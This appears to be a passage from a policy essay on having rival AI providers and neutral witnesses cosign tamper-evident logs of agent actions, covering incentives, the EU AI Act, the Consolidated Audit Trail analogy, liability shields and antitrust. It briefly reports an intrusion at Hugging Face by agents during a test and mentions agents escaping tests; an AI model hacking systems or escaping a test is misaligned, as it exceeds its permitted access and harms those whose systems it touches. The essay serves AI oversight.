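The left side is what the provider can expect from continuing to exchange cosignatures, and the right side is what it gets by taking one last cosignature and giving none. With the numbers above, *p* must be at least one in four for continuing to be worthwhile. A gatekeeper's penalty of 5 raises the value of a cosignature to 9, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. Providers that exchange cosignatures every ten minutes will nearly always expect another round, so reciprocity should usually hold.

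The threat of retaliation is weakest between unequal partners. A large provider with ten other witnesses loses almost nothing when a small rival stops signing, so its *v* is close to zero. A provider that is about to leave the market also has little to lose. Automatic retaliation would be a mistake, because one company's server failure would make the other stop signing, and both logs would stall. Waiting a day before responding would avoid most of these stalls.

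### Refusing to cosign as sabotage

The calculations so far assume that B doesn't care how A fares, but a competitor may gain from A's trouble. If a gatekeeper such as a payment network turned away agents whose logs lacked fresh cosignatures, B could take some of A's customers by letting its witness stop cosigning. With a penalty of 5, B saves 1 by refusing and loses 9 if A retaliates, so it gains overall if the customers it takes are worth more than 8 to it. If B has other witnesses, it needs to take far fewer customers.

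B wouldn't have to refuse openly. If its witness had a 99% uptime target, B could use all 7.2 hours of the month's allowed downtime on the day A launches a product. It could also be slow to add A's new key to its list when A replaces an old one. The witness protocol doesn't have witnesses sign their refusals, so A couldn't easily prove to others what B's server had replied. Uptime monitors such as the one Geomys runs would miss selective refusals, because they submit their own test log, which B would have no reason to turn away. A would have to publish its own record of each witness's response times.

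Fines would work better against false cosignatures than against missing ones. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), auditors vote on whether an add-on for an AI model is malicious, and those on the losing side pay a fine of twice a base reward. In a simulation of 600 rounds, auditors who kept voting dishonestly lost their deposits and their reputations. The paper's analysis of a single vote assumes that the other 19 auditors are honest. Fining a witness for a false cosignature wouldn't require a vote, because two conflicting cosignatures from one key prove the fault. But a missing cosignature doesn't prove misconduct, and fining every outage would drive away volunteers.

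The practical remedy is to have spare witnesses. Under a 7-of-10 policy with no more than three rivals among the ten, the rivals can't stop the log even if they all refuse to cosign. They also can't create a split view by themselves, because that takes at least four colluding witnesses.

The spare witnesses have to sign regularly from the start, because a witness that A recruited in an emergency couldn't vouch for anything before that day.

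### Rivals or neutral witnesses

Customers may trust a rival as a witness more than a non-profit that the provider supports, because the rival would lose by helping to hide a competitor's misconduct. This reason is weaker when all the providers engage in the same misconduct. An AI company also has engineers on call, which most current witness operators lack.

Every witness runs much the same software, so a rival's suspicion doesn't improve the check itself. It could matter once a proof fails, because a witness doesn't have to keep the failed request as evidence. A rival would surely keep it and might publish it the same day, while a witness that depended on the provider's money might be tempted to delete it. The rival might also present an accident, like Venafi's restored backup, as fraud.

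Neutral witnesses would not gain customers by refusing to sign, and a provider can use them without negotiating with a competitor. Funding is still their weakness, because volunteers can lose interest and Kuan's planned service would presumably charge the companies whose logs it checked.

Neutrality matters much more for anyone who has to read the records than for a witness. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, called for outside investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. No provider would give a competitor that access. A competitor's witness needs only a few hashes and two sizes, so a provider could safely use rivals to fill the last places in a quorum, as long as enough neutral witnesses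 sign to keep the log running without them.

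## Whether regulation could require mutual witnessing

Providers may never voluntarily give rivals those last places in the quorum, in which case a government might try to require it. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States don't require anything close to this.

| Rule | Logs of what AI systems do | Tamper evidence | Outside holder | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Required for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | No | No | No |
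| EU rules on qualified electronic ledgers | Optional | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's and New York's frontier-AI laws | No | No | No | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Not specified | No | No, though an outsider audits the company's controls | No |

### Record-keeping in Europe

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A business that hires a hosted agent may therefore have few logs to keep, because they are on the provider's servers.

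"High-risk" covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and the safety parts of some regulated products. An agent that publishes code packages could easily fall outside that category. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 12 lists what to record, including the names of the people who checked a match. The article doesn't address whether someone could alter the record afterwards.

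Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In the Singapore Consensus report that advised logging agents' reasoning, they write that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are "automatic, tamper-evident, and comprehensive". But none of the official texts they quote in support, from the OECD, China and the EU, mentions tampering. Their examples of tamper evidence come from companies, such as IBM and Alibaba Cloud. Tamper evidence seems to be an industry practice that regulators have yet to adopt.

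The EU has also delayed its logging duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A separate EU law, the 2024 revision of the rules on electronic identification, does deal with tampering. It defines a qualified electronic ledger, which must record data so that any later change is "immediately detectable". One or more qualified trust service providers must run the ledger. National authorities supervise these companies, and outside assessors audit them at least every two years. Courts presume that the ledger's records are intact and in the right order, though not that their contents are true. Anyone who disputes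 that presumption has to produce evidence.

An AI provider could hire such a company to keep its agent log. That would resemble Meta's arrangement with Cloudflare, with a public supervisor added. But the law doesn't require anyone to use a qualified ledger. It also doesn't require outside cosignatures, so an operator that colluded with the provider could still create a split view.

### State laws and the White House Accord

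California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025) concern safety plans and incidents, and neither requires developers to log what their agents do. California requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours.

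These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Outsiders can rarely establish that date, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A cosigned log would help only if the developer also logged its internal alerts.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary promises signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The safeguards should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A company could hardly monitor that without logs, but the accord does not specify how to do it.

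The signatories of the US AI accord, which Trump called morally binding, agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes their commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They must have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

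An auditor and a witness would make up for each other's weaknesses. The auditor can read records but usually arrives weeks later and works from the company's own copies, so the auditor might not notice if an employee had changed a record in the meantime. If a witness had cosigned a checkpoint on the day the record was made, the auditor could detect the change by recomputing the root hash from the records.

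The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt witnessing without waiting for a law. Each signatory has five others that could cosign its log. If four of the five had to sign, three would have to collude to create a split view, and the log could keep running if one witness went down. But all six companies are American and may share an interest in hiding the same kind of failure, so they would still need outside witnesses. Microsoft and Amazon, which host many agents, haven't signed the agreement.

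The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories' statement in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A legislature that did so could learn from a record that another group of competitors had to build together.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, then recovered it. Regulators investigating this "flash crash" had no single record of orders across all the exchanges. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, ordered the exchanges to build one. The order also covered the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that supervises brokers. Together they built the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

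The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes the systems that preceded the consolidated audit trail. Brokers used to answer questions about trades on blue paper forms, which an electronic version replaced in the late 1980s. A 1996 legal settlement required FINRA's predecessor to build an audit trail for shares listed on Nasdaq, and another in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build their own. Chrome's logging rule developed similarly, applying to Symantec before everyone else.

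Exchanges and brokers now report each order when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute it. A FINRA subsidiary links the reports into a history of the order. Linking records from the older systems was slow and unreliable, partly because they often had no field in common. Logs of AI agents could easily have the same fault. If OpenAI and RubyGems logged the same request under different numbers, an investigator would have to match millions of entries by time and guesswork.

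The exchanges and FINRA own the CAT's operating company "on an equal basis", according to an SEC notice, and each has one vote on its governing committee. But 17 of the 27 owners on the SEC's April 2026 list belong to Cboe, Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, so those three groups together have a majority. A witness system would have the same problem if it counted four witnesses with one owner as four independent votes.

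The CAT is useful. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has used CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT further. But the exchanges did not report that they had fully implemented it until July 2024, twelve years after the SEC's order and fourteen after the crash. The exchanges and the SEC spent the first four of those twelve years settling the plan.

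A witnessing rule should need much less engineering time, because the protocol exists and volunteers already run it. But providers could take years to agree on who counts as independent if a legislature left that to them. A regulator would do better to publish the first list of witnesses itself.

### Who pays for the CAT

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was $248 million. After the SEC cut some of the requirements, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million.

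Most of the overrun seems to come from the number of records. The planners expected 14.6 trillion a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. The 2016 cost estimate divided by the expected volume is about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume is about $1.60. The exchanges were spending over four times the original estimate even though each record cost less to process than planned.

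A witness's costs don't grow with the number of records, so a sharp increase in AI agents would hardly affect them. The agents' providers would have to store the extra records, as many already do.

The owners and the brokers have fought for years over who pays for the CAT. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding order that let the exchanges pass all their CAT costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the order in court, and on 25 July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw it out. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the CAT itself intact. InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* gives the court's two main reasons. The SEC hadn't explained why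 the exchanges could now shift the whole cost, and it had relied on its 2016 cost estimates when the real figures were much higher.

The owners then disagreed over their next proposal, which limited how each could pass on its share. FINRA (2025), one of the owners, called that limit unlawful. In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary two-year funding model. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the model splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Eight days after the approval, the American Securities Association returned to the Eleventh Circuit.

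In August the SEC's chairman told the exchanges that he wanted the agency to take over the CAT. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, blamed "persistent cost, governance, and funding issues" and expected the transition to take until late 2027. The SEC published its proposal on 20 November. According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the agency concluded that the CAT had become hard to administer because 29 organisations owned it by then. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data, but to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, so brokers and their customers would probably still bear the cost.

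Brokers wanted the SEC to control the CAT directly. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, from their trade association, SIFMA, criticizes the owners' "insular decision making". The brokers were paying for a system that other companies governed.

A regulator that required witnessing should therefore decide who pays before anyone builds the system, explain how it divided the costs, and keep its cost estimates current. It should also avoid making one group of companies pay for a system that another group controls.

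### What the CAT collected

The original plan called for the CAT to collect investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. A single database holding all of this was an obvious target for thieves, and some critics objected to the government having it at all. The SEC waived the collection of social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and of Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it made the changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already had.

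The SEC did less to protect the data that remained. It had proposed stronger security rules for the CAT in October 2020, but Mondaq's *SEC Formally Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* reports that it abandoned them in June 2025. Removing the personal data reduced the harm a thief could do, but it also meant that investigators had to keep using the electronic successor to the old blue forms to find out who had placed an order.

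Regulators who wanted a central database of everything AI agents do would face the same choice on a larger scale, since agents read people's mail. Witnessing mostly avoids that choice because the records stay with the provider until an investigator has grounds to ask for them. But it also means nobody can search across all providers for a pattern, which is the kind of search the CAT is for.

Exchanges jointly own the CAT's database and share its costs, as Sectigo once shared the cost of a competitor's log, but the CAT never made them vouch for one another. A law that made AI companies sign each other's checkpoints would go further in that respect, although it would require far less work.

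### The least a rule would have to specify

A workable rule could be short. These terms are one possible starting point:

| Element | Term |
|---|---|
| Which logs | All actions that a large provider's agents take on other people's systems, including during the provider's own tests |
| Quorum | Seven of ten witnesses, within ten minutes |
| Independence | One vote per owner, none for the log's own provider, and no more than three for other AI providers |
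| Uptime | 99% a month, with no outage longer than an hour |
| Penalty | A daily fine for having no cosigned log; removal from the list, and possibly a fine, for signing two histories |
| Who pays | Each provider for its own log and witness; all large providers together for the neutral witnesses |

The regulation would have to cover tests, because the intrusion at Hugging Face came from one. It should also require a shared request number, so that investigators can match a provider's log to the other party's records without the trouble they had before the CAT.

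For the quorum, the regulator could pick seven neutral witnesses to sign every log, then assign each log three rival companies as witnesses. It would choose the rivals by lot to stop two friendly companies from pairing up. Everyone who checks a given log would use the same list of ten witnesses, which the regulator would replace one at a time.

Ten suitable witnesses don't exist yet, and waiting for them would probably take a long time. A regulator could instead begin with four, at most one of them a rival, and require three signatures. This is the smallest arrangement that can withstand one dishonest witness.

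The limit on outages keeps a rival from using its whole monthly downtime allowance on a competitor's launch day. If all three rivals refused to sign at once, a log would need signatures from all seven of its neutral witnesses. If each of those were available 99% of the time and failed independently, all seven would be available at once about 93% of the time. The rule could also require witnesses to sign their refusals, so that a provider could prove it had been refused.

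A rule requiring mutual witnessing shouldn't make agents stop working whenever too few witnesses cosign the log, because a hospital might depend on one of those agents. The provider could keep logging and get the cosignatures late. This would leave a visible gap, which the provider would have to explain.

The fine for having no log could be fairly small if neutral witnesses were available. In the earlier example with two providers, keeping a log cost its owner 2 units more than it brought in, so any penalty above 2 would change the decision. Fining a provider before there were enough witnesses would punish it for something it couldn't fix. If a witness signed two histories after restoring an old backup and reported it at once, it should lose its key and its place on the list for a while. It probably shouldn't be fined, because volunteers would leave.

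Suppose each neutral witness cost $300,000 a year, nearly all of it for on-call staff. This is a guess, since no operator has published a figure. Seven witnesses would cost $2.1 million a year, or $175,000 for each of twelve large providers. The total would be just over 1% of the CAT's 2026 budget. The regulator could collect the money and pay the witnesses, so that none of them depended on a particular log owner.

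With that much money, the regulator might not need rivals to witness each other, because it could fund ten neutral witnesses for about $3 million. The main reason to compel AI companies to do it is that they already have engineers on call and could start within months. A law could require mutual witnessing for the first few years and drop the requirement once enough neutral operators were established.

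### Small firms

An on-call rota could be a serious expense for a company of ten people, even though it costs OpenAI nothing extra. California handles this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a witnessing rule could use a similar threshold.

But a small company can run many agents, and they can do as much damage as a large company's. A sensible compromise would require smaller firms to keep a log and submit it to witnesses, but not to run a witness or pay the levy. Witnesses could handle the load. If 50,000 logs each sent a checkpoint every ten minutes, a witness would receive about 83 requests a second, far fewer than in IPng's load test. Small firms would still have to store the records and might have to produce them in court, so the rule could also exempt agents that only read public pages.

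### Foreign providers

A country can regulate foreign companies that sell to its residents, as the AI Act already does for providers that put their systems on the EU market. Such rules don't cover someone abroad who downloads a model and directs agents at a foreign registry. For models that anyone can download, the requirement would have to apply to whoever runs the agent, and a criminal would ignore it. Registries and other services could still reject agents without a cosigned log, as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

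Foreign witnesses are harder for a legislature to accept because it can't easily fine them, but it can remove them from the list. It also has a good reason to include them. Under a 7-of-10 policy, a government that can coerce only three witnesses can't produce a split view. If the rule allowed only domestic witnesses, the government that wrote it could coerce enough of them to produce one.

Separate national lists would cause more trouble. Suppose an American and a European regulator each demand seven signatures from a list of ten, and the lists have *s* witnesses in common. There are $20 - s$ witnesses altogether, and a provider needs 14 signatures to show the regulators different histories. With *f* colluders among the shared witnesses, it can do so when

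$$20 - s + f \ge 14, \quad \text{that is,} \quad f \ge s - 6$$

If the regulators share six witnesses or fewer, the provider needs no accomplices. If they share eight, it needs two accomplices, and it needs four only if the lists are identical. So two governments could each pass a sound rule and still leave a provider free to show them different logs. To prevent this, they would have to agree on most of the witnesses, which might be easier between the US and the EU than between either of them and China.

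### Fixing a technology in law

Laws change slowly, and quantum computers may be able to forge the signatures that logs use today. A statute that named a hash function or a version of the witness protocol could end up requiring something insecure. Chrome can correct a mistake in its next update, whereas the SEC has spent years adjusting the CAT through exemptions, amendments and now a replacement rule.

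The EU's wording for qualified ledgers avoids this by describing a result, which is that changes must be "immediately detectable". But it doesn't specify who must be able to detect them, so an operator could argue that detection by its own staff is enough. A witnessing law could instead require that a provider be unable to get two conflicting histories accepted without the help of a stated number of independent parties. The regulator could then list the approved methods in a separate document and revise it every year or two.

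To test compliance, an auditor could work with the provider to build a log with one altered record and submit it to the real witnesses under a test key. The auditor would then try to get customers' software to accept both the original and the altered version. Trail of Bits recommended this kind of test after reviewing Meta's system, and the test would work with whatever technology the provider had chosen.

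## Liability safe harbors and competition law

A legislature could encourage witnessing without requiring it, by removing some of the legal risk. A safe harbor is a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Two recent U.S. attempts are a federal law for companies that share information about cyberattacks and a California bill for developers of certified AI. Competition law is a separate obstacle, because mutual witnessing requires rivals to work together.

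### How lawsuits discourage good records

Suppose ten customers each sue a provider for $1 million, and its agents caused the damage in six of the cases. Without a log, the courts have to guess, and five customers win. With a reliable log, the courts would decide every case correctly, and the provider would pay $6 million instead of $5 million. Its lawyers would have a reason to advise against logging, even though the log would clear it in four cases. If the agents were at fault in only three cases, the log would save the provider $2 million.

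Legal fees aside, keeping a log saves a provider money if its agent is at fault in a smaller share of claims than customers would win without the log. Providers whose agents are most often at fault therefore have the most reason not to keep one.

Courts can change this calculation by holding missing records against the company that lost them. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of relevant electronic records that a company should have kept because it expected a lawsuit. If the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep them and nothing can replace them, the judge can order the measures needed to undo the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it. If these penalties let eight of the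 ten customers win, having no records would cost the provider $8 million, and the log would be cheaper.

But the rule punishes companies for losing records, not for failing to make them. Unless a statute requires a log, a provider usually does nothing wrong by recording very little, or by deleting everything on a schedule before any dispute is foreseeable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further. A court must presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A provider without a log would struggle to rebut this presumption. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help an organisation in RubyGems' position.

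Witnessing makes lost records much harder to explain away. Suppose a witness cosigned a log of 1,000 records in May, and in October the provider gives a court only 940. Nobody can dispute that 60 are missing, and the provider can't invent replacements because the root hash wouldn't match. This evidence helps the court, but it also gives a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against a witnessed log. In the earlier example with two providers, a liability shield that cut the legal cost of a log by more than 2 units would have had the same effect as a fine of that size.

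### Three possible shields

| Who or what it protects | Conduct it would reward | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A witness that cosigns in good faith | Volunteering to witness | Passing off collusion as an accident |
| A provider whose agent log has witnesses | Keeping a full log | Recording careless conduct perfectly and escaping the bill |
| Information that companies exchange about logs and incidents | Warning others early | Trading commercial secrets, or hiding evidence |

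The shield for witnesses is the easiest to justify. US law sometimes holds a business liable for carelessly giving false information to people who rely on it. Since a witness vouches only for a log's consistency, a lawsuit over the log's contents should fail. But a volunteer such as IPng might have to pay lawyers for a year before winning. A shield would let a judge dismiss the case at the start.

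A witness should lose its protection if its key signs two conflicting histories, unless it had already reported that it lost data. The protection also shouldn't cover refusals to sign. Otherwise, a witness could stall a competitor's log on launch day without legal risk.

Shielding the provider from liability is much harder to justify. If a cosigned log shows that an agent deleted a customer's files, the log proves the customer's case, and good record-keeping seems a poor reason to excuse the provider. A more modest rule would have courts presume that a cosigned log is unaltered unless someone shows otherwise, much as EU courts do for qualified ledgers.

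Another option is to limit how plaintiffs can use certain records. US courts don't accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that owners aren't afraid to make repairs. A similar rule could stop a jury from treating a plan that an agent considered and rejected as proof of fault. Providers would be tempted to label other embarrassing records "rejected plans", so the rule should apply only when the log shows that the agent never tried to carry out the plan.

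Legal protection for shared information should cover the copy a company sends, not the original in its own files. Otherwise a company could protect an embarrassing record by sending it to a competitor.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is an example of a liability shield for sharing information. It lets companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and defences against it, with each other and with the government. Nobody has to share anything or act on what they receive, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains.

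Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists the benefits companies get in return: an exemption from antitrust law, protection for confidential legal advice, confidential treatment of business information they give the government, and precedence over conflicting state law. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) adds that the Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their networks, but not over operating defensive measures. The Act's protections don't cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists.

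The Act probably covers urgent warnings between rivals. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face could probably have relied on it when sending other companies the commands that the intruding agents had run. The Act probably doesn't cover the daily cosigning of checkpoints, because a log's size and root hash don't describe a threat.

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has struggled to renew it. It lapsed on 1 October 2025 when the government shut down, and again for a few days around the end of January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed a retroactive renewal that ran to 30 September. A stopgap spending law then extended the Act to 11 December. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

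MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support a section of the House's annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. But a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed 50 to 46 in July. After the November elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. In early December, the Act was again days from expiring.

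The evidence that the Act increased sharing is weak. WilmerHale notes that the Department of Homeland Security sent companies 12 million threat indicators and defensive measures in 2020, up from 300,000 in 2017. Those figures cover only what the department sent out, not what companies shared with each other, and they start two years after the Act passed. Wiley Rein credits cooperation between companies and the FBI with helping to contain Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed intrusion into American telephone networks, but the companies might have cooperated without the Act.

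The first lapse was a rough test of this. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the lapse seemed to have little effect on sharing. The shield may matter less than its supporters believe, but the lapse lasted only about six weeks, and many companies may have carried on as before because they expected Congress to renew the Act.

Such a lapse would harm a witness network more than it harms companies that exchange warnings, because those companies can resume later. If witnesses stopped signing for six weeks, a provider could rewrite anything it had logged in that time until they resumed. Legal protection for witnesses should therefore be permanent, or at least continue to cover arrangements that began while it was in force.

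### California's SB 813

As first written, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its provider could have used the certification as a complete defence in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

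Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. They expected that independent experts would update safety standards faster than agencies could, and that legal clarity would give developers a reason to meet those standards.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the official analysis for the bill's first hearing, objects mainly that a safe harbor would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which makes companies careful. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer. Companies would have been liable only for intentional misconduct, so they would also have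 been safer not looking for dangers, because a company couldn't intend a harm it didn't know about.

The analysis also warned of a race to the bottom, because certifiers would compete for customers, lenient ones would attract more, and the worst penalty a certifier faced was losing its designation. No certificate could cover everything a complex system might do after release. A coalition of advocacy groups objected to handing a government function to private bodies, and noted that the attorney general seemed obliged to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

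The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that the bill's liability shield was unnecessary because a company that follows a good safety standard can already tell a court so, and the court can accept that as reasonable care. This argument seems right, and it implies that immunity matters mainly when the standard is too weak to persuade a judge. Business groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague, and TechNet, a technology lobby group, wanted the state to use existing standards bodies.

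McNerney first weakened the shield and then dropped it, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The court presumes that the developer took due care, until the injured person produces evidence against it |
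| Signed on 9 September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a state scheme for approving expert AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the meaning of "relevant to, but not conclusive of" is unclear, but that courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

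A court could treat a cosigned log the same way. The log would be good evidence of what an agent did, though it would not settle whether the provider had been careful. But judges can usually admit such evidence already, so a provider worried that its own records would be used against it would gain little from this treatment.

The critics' objections apply fully to any immunity for providers but hardly at all to immunity for witnesses. A witness doesn't control the agents, and protecting it from liability wouldn't make anyone less careful with them.

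### Federal bills in 2026

Two bills in Congress include narrower protections. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report on a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff. The proposal would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. Bloomberg's source said that lawmakers had added it to the defence bill, so its future may be as uncertain as that bill's. The exemption would cover a report that a rival's agents had escaped a test, but again it probably wouldn't cover ordinary cosigning.

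The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a federal board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. If the rule protected only the findings, an injured company could still demand the provider's log and use it to prove its case. This would be better than the immunity California rejected, because the board could learn from an incident without depriving the victim of evidence.

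### When rivals may work together

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects, but they judge most technical cooperation by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. Mutual witnessing doesn't set prices, limit what anyone sells or decide when a model comes out, so it should be fairly easy to defend.

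An agreement to slow AI development is much riskier. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see such a deal as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. Nine days after Amodei's call, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a private lawsuit accusing the four companies of making such a deal at the expense of paying subscribers.

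AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics argue that an exemption would protect the companies more than the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

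That last argument supports witnessing, because if the law already allows narrow technical cooperation, providers can start without waiting for Congress and can't easily blame antitrust law if they don't. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, likewise said in September that the company didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In December 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described collaborations they would not normally challenge. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity that remains useful, the agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

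Providers could also describe a witnessing scheme to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits, in which a winning plaintiff can collect three times its losses. A statute on joint research can reduce those damages to actual losses if the companies register their project, but running a witness may not count as research.

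The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are still the main EU text. Under them, most joint technical standards are acceptable if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. An open witness protocol meets these conditions easily, but a closed group of AI companies that witnessed only each other's logs might not.

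### Log sizes as commercial information

The guidelines are stricter about data. Competitors that learn each other's current output can more easily stop competing, even if they never discuss prices. In 1992 the Commission banned a scheme through which tractor makers in the UK could see each other's recent sales in detail, and the EU's courts upheld the ban. A few companies held most of that market, as is also true of advanced AI.

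A witness that receives a rival's log size every ten minutes can see how busy the rival's agents are. If six providers witnessed each other, each could continuously track the activity of the other five. Even if none of them wanted this information, a regulator would ask why a safety measure required sharing it.

It doesn't, because the private trees described earlier would turn each chart into a straight line. Before they exchange the first checkpoint, providers should agree to use these trees and to avoid separate logs for each customer.

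### Refusing to witness a newcomer

A provider that decides on its own not to witness another company's log rarely breaks US law unless it is close to a monopoly. If several providers agree to refuse, they may be organising a boycott.

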